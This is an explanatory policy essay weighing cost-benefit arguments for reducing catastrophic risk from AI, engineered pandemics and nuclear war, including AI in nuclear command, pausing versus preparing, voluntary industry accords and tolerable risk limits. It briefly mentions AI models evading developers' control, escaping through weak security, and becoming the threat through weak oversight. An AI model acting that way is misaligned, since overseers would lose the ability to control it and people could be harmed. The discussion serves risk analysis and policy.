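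1. They take Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%.
2. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so an average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. This is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
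3. A ten-year programme of precautions would cost less than $400 billion and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. Multiplying 0.1% by 5/9 and by 330 million Americans gives a little over 180,000 lives saved in expectation. At $7 million each, they are worth about $1.27 trillion.
5. If the government pays at the start and the benefit arrives only at the end, discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup>, or $646 billion.

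The $7 million is the "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate is $11.8 million, and $7 million is the lowest figure in its range.

The programme would cost about $1,200 and produce benefits worth about $1,960 per American. About 80% of the benefit would go to people already alive. The benefit is more than 20 times the cost under the figures Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, which include a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk.

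The estimated reduction in risk is the least well-supported number. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge set of worlds that differ only in the facts people are uncertain about, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Nobody has measured this effect, although the claim sounds modest. If the risk were ten times lower than estimated and the programme reduced it by the same proportion, the benefit would be about $65 billion, far less than the cost.

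Their 17% also combines different outcomes. Ord's figure for AI includes futures in which people survive under permanent subjection, so not all of it represents 5 billion deaths. Not every full-scale nuclear war would kill that many people either. Only the largest of the six wars that Lili Xia's team modelled killed that many, and Shulman himself expects a milder nuclear winter. However, 5% may be too low for the chance of nuclear war. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* estimates a yearly hazard of roughly 0.1% to 1% when countries keep weapons on high alert, or between 10% and 63% over a century, although it also finds that the hazard has probably fallen since the Cold War.

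Another objection is that the programme is mostly about pandemics. Shulman and Thornley itemise $320 billion in costs, of which about $300 billion would go on measures such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in waste water. They argue that these are worth buying just to prevent another Covid-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost per year. The case for them therefore doesn't depend on forecasts of anything unprecedented, but it also provides little evidence about AI or nuclear war.

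Shulman and Thornley allow about $10 billion each for AI and nuclear weapons. By their own method, that $20 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 32,000. This is a much easier test than the whole programme has to meet. But lack of money is probably not the main obstacle. Taking missiles off alert costs little, but governments keep them ready to launch because they fear a surprise attack. The main drawback of slowing AI would be the delay to its benefits, which the $10 billion does not include.

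Shulman and Thornley also claim that voters would accept a policy based on cost-benefit analysis but reject one that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. The second policy might pay researchers to stay away from risky technologies, build sealed underground colonies and cut pensions to fund them. Voters probably would reject that, but they may not be keen on the cheaper policy either, since Americans gave preventing extinction a low priority in the study by Coleman and colleagues.

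The distinction between catastrophe and extinction matters little in this scheme, because preventing the deaths of people alive today justifies nearly all the spending. The exception is refuges that would help survivors rebuild civilisation, which do little for the present generation. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund these only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them.

### Measures that reduce both kinds of risk

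Many precautions are worth taking whichever danger a government fears more. Vaccines and protective equipment would help against a natural pandemic, a terrorist's virus or a disease designed by a hostile AI. Independent tests could reveal that an AI model helps people make weapons or evades its developers' control. Better computer security makes it harder for thieves to steal a model and for a model to escape.

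The Federation of American Scientists recommends looking for policies like these, which hold up across several possible futures. Its report draws on workshops with more than 300 people, and the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, paid for it. It uses a formula common in national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

AI could increase all three by making attackers more capable, adding systems that nobody fully understands and leaving less time to respond. If each rose by a quarter, the risk would almost double (1.25<sup>3</sup> ≈ 1.95). Cutting each by a fifth would roughly halve the risk, which is a reason to prefer several modest precautions to one perfect defence. The formula works less well for loss of control, because the factors are no longer separate. As the Federation points out, a weakness in the oversight of a powerful AI could turn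 the AI itself into the threat.

### When AI makes nuclear war more likely

People agree that nuclear war would be a catastrophe but dispute whether AI is an existential threat. That difference matters least where AI could cause a nuclear war. Suppose AI in military systems raises the yearly chance of nuclear war from 0.5% to 0.6%. The chance over a century then rises from 39% to 45%. A government would have reason to prevent that even if it was certain that nobody would ever build a superintelligence.

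Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe six ways AI in or around nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. The most obvious precaution is to keep AI away from the decision to launch. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to do this, and proposes extending the agreement to every nuclear-armed state. If a joint declaration proves too difficult, leaders could announce the policy separately.

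Such an agreement would not prevent the danger that Slovic and Lin fear, in which people remain nominally in charge but AI influences what they know and how quickly they must react. In their hypothetical exercise, AI correctly detects that an enemy's mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets this as possible preparation. The crisis becomes more dangerous even though the AI made no error and recommended no action.

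Accurate information might not be enough even without AI. Slovic and Lin report a survey experiment that asked nearly 3,000 American adults to choose between continuing a ground war and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, as Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino's experiment did. Some participants read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read that it would kill 2 million. The researchers later showed them both nuclear options together.

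| What participants could choose besides the ground war | Share choosing a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| A strike killing 100,000 | 31.6% |
| A strike killing 2 million | 27.6% |
| Either strike | 40%, including 5.1% for the one killing 2 million |

Among participants who saw only one strike option, support was just four percentage points lower when the strike would kill twenty times as many people. Slovic and Lin attribute this to "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings don't increase in proportion to the number of victims. Seeing both options led participants to reject the larger strike, but it also made the smaller one look moderate, and overall support for using a nuclear weapon rose.

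An online survey differs greatly from a real crisis, in which a president would have advisers. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of the Pentagon's current review, which aims to give the president more nuclear options. The result also suggests that more accurate AI would not by itself make its users more careful. Slovic and Lin therefore want institutional safeguards against leaders' worst impulses. For AI connected with nuclear weapons, the Federation proposes stricter approval for riskier uses, independent review, records that investigators can audit, and tests of how people behave when they work with the system.

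AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes the more reassuring view that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. It may disagree with Slovic and Lin less than it seems to, because they also expect a human to make the fatal decision. Policymakers should test the official and the AI system together, because a law that only requires a human to authorize a launch would leave most of this danger in place.

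### Pause or prepare?

The distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable disasters matters much more when a government has to choose between slowing AI down and preparing for a disaster. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster, which would kill 500 million people if it is recoverable and all 8.2 billion if it is not. Better hospitals, backup power and food stores would halve the deaths in a recoverable disaster but would not help in an unrecoverable one. A pause would lower the chance of either kind from 10% to 8%.

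| Share of disasters that are unrecoverable | Expected deaths if nobody acts | Lives saved by preparing | Lives saved by pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58 million | 25 million | 12 million |
| 10% | 127 million | 23 million | 25 million |
| 50% | 435 million | 13 million | 87 million |

With these invented figures, pausing saves more lives if over about 8% of possible disasters are unrecoverable. Two ministers could agree on the chance of a disaster and still choose differently because only one expects people to recover.

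A country can prepare alone, which gives preparation a large practical advantage over a pause, since a pause may achieve nothing if a less careful rival takes the lead. But a government can end a pause that proves unnecessary, whereas extinction is irreversible. This argument supports a temporary pause better than a permanent ban, because Ord would count permanently giving up technological progress as a possible existential catastrophe.

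Governments can work on both prevention and preparation, and the two seldom compete for the same money. The greater danger is that governments will use preparation as an excuse to neglect prevention. CNAS presents resilience at home as a way for the United States to pursue AI's benefits with more confidence, which makes sense if the likely disasters are recoverable. The Federation also recommends resilience but adds that it "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

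Policymakers also have to decide how long to wait for evidence. Willis and colleagues advise governments to develop plans and strategies once adequate evidence supports a risk assessment, and they found little evidence of any kind about AI. Waiting is reasonable for dangers that give some warning or do limited damage the first time, but an unrecoverable disaster may do neither. For such a disaster, it is more useful to ask, as the Federation does, whether the evidence will arrive in time for policymakers to change course.

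Politics may determine which measures policymakers choose before the evidence does. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted US-based experts in AI technology and policy. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026), the experts considered nearly all the measures desirable but doubted that mandatory ones were feasible in the current political climate. They were more hopeful about voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks.

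The US government has since chosen the voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump announced an accord with the heads of several large technology companies, two weeks after calling talk of AI's dangers a hoax. The executives promised internal controls, independent external audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that it has no effective means of enforcement.

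Voluntary promises are better suited to harms that people can repair. If one of five companies breaks its promise and causes a $1 billion loss, courts can award damages and legislators can write a stricter rule. If the harm would be irreparable, everyone's safety may depend on the least reliable company. If each of the five independently has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 59% (0.9<sup>5</sup>).

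Government inspectors would also help establish whether companies are exaggerating the danger to shape the rules or sell the remedy, a suspicion that *AI apocalypse now?* (Muldowney, 2026) describes. An agency with its own experts and access to the models could find out whether a company was hiding a danger or inventing one. The Federation bases all its other recommendations on this kind of expertise.

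### How much risk is tolerable?

Regulators often set limits for ordinary dangers by trial and error. If a new type of aircraft crashes too often, they ground it, investigate and change the rules. They can't correct a limit on extinction risk this way, because nobody would survive the failure that showed it was too high.

Such a limit also has to apply to the total risk, because a regulator who looks at each model separately might never notice how the risks add up. Suppose a regulator lets a company release a new AI model if the chance that it will end humanity is no more than 1 in 10,000. If five companies each released six models a year, there would be 300 releases in a decade, and the combined risk could reach 3%. To keep the total for the decade below 0.1%, the risk from each model would have to stay below about 1 in 300,000.

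Shulman and Thornley's method is one way to decide how low the limit should be. If each life is valued at $7 million, a 0.1% chance of killing everyone costs 330 million Americans about $2.3 trillion, and a one in a million chance costs them $2.3 billion. A project would be acceptable only if its expected benefits exceeded this cost. A system that could help cure cancer might well justify the smaller risk. The larger risk would be much harder to justify, particularly since its cost rises to $57 trillion, about half of the world's yearly economic output, if every life in the world is valued equally.

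This is less strict than the limits that Adrian Kent derived from the rules on radioactive waste, and it lets a very useful technology carry more risk than a useless one. But it is a flawed guide to what is fair, because US agencies estimate the value of a life mainly from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. Those workers know about the danger and are paid for it. A company that builds a superintelligence would expose 8.2 billion people to a risk that most of them have not accepted, and if it went wrong, no court could make the company compensate them, as one can after an industrial accident. Consent to an existential risk therefore has to come beforehand, and since nobody can ask everyone, it would have to come from their governments.
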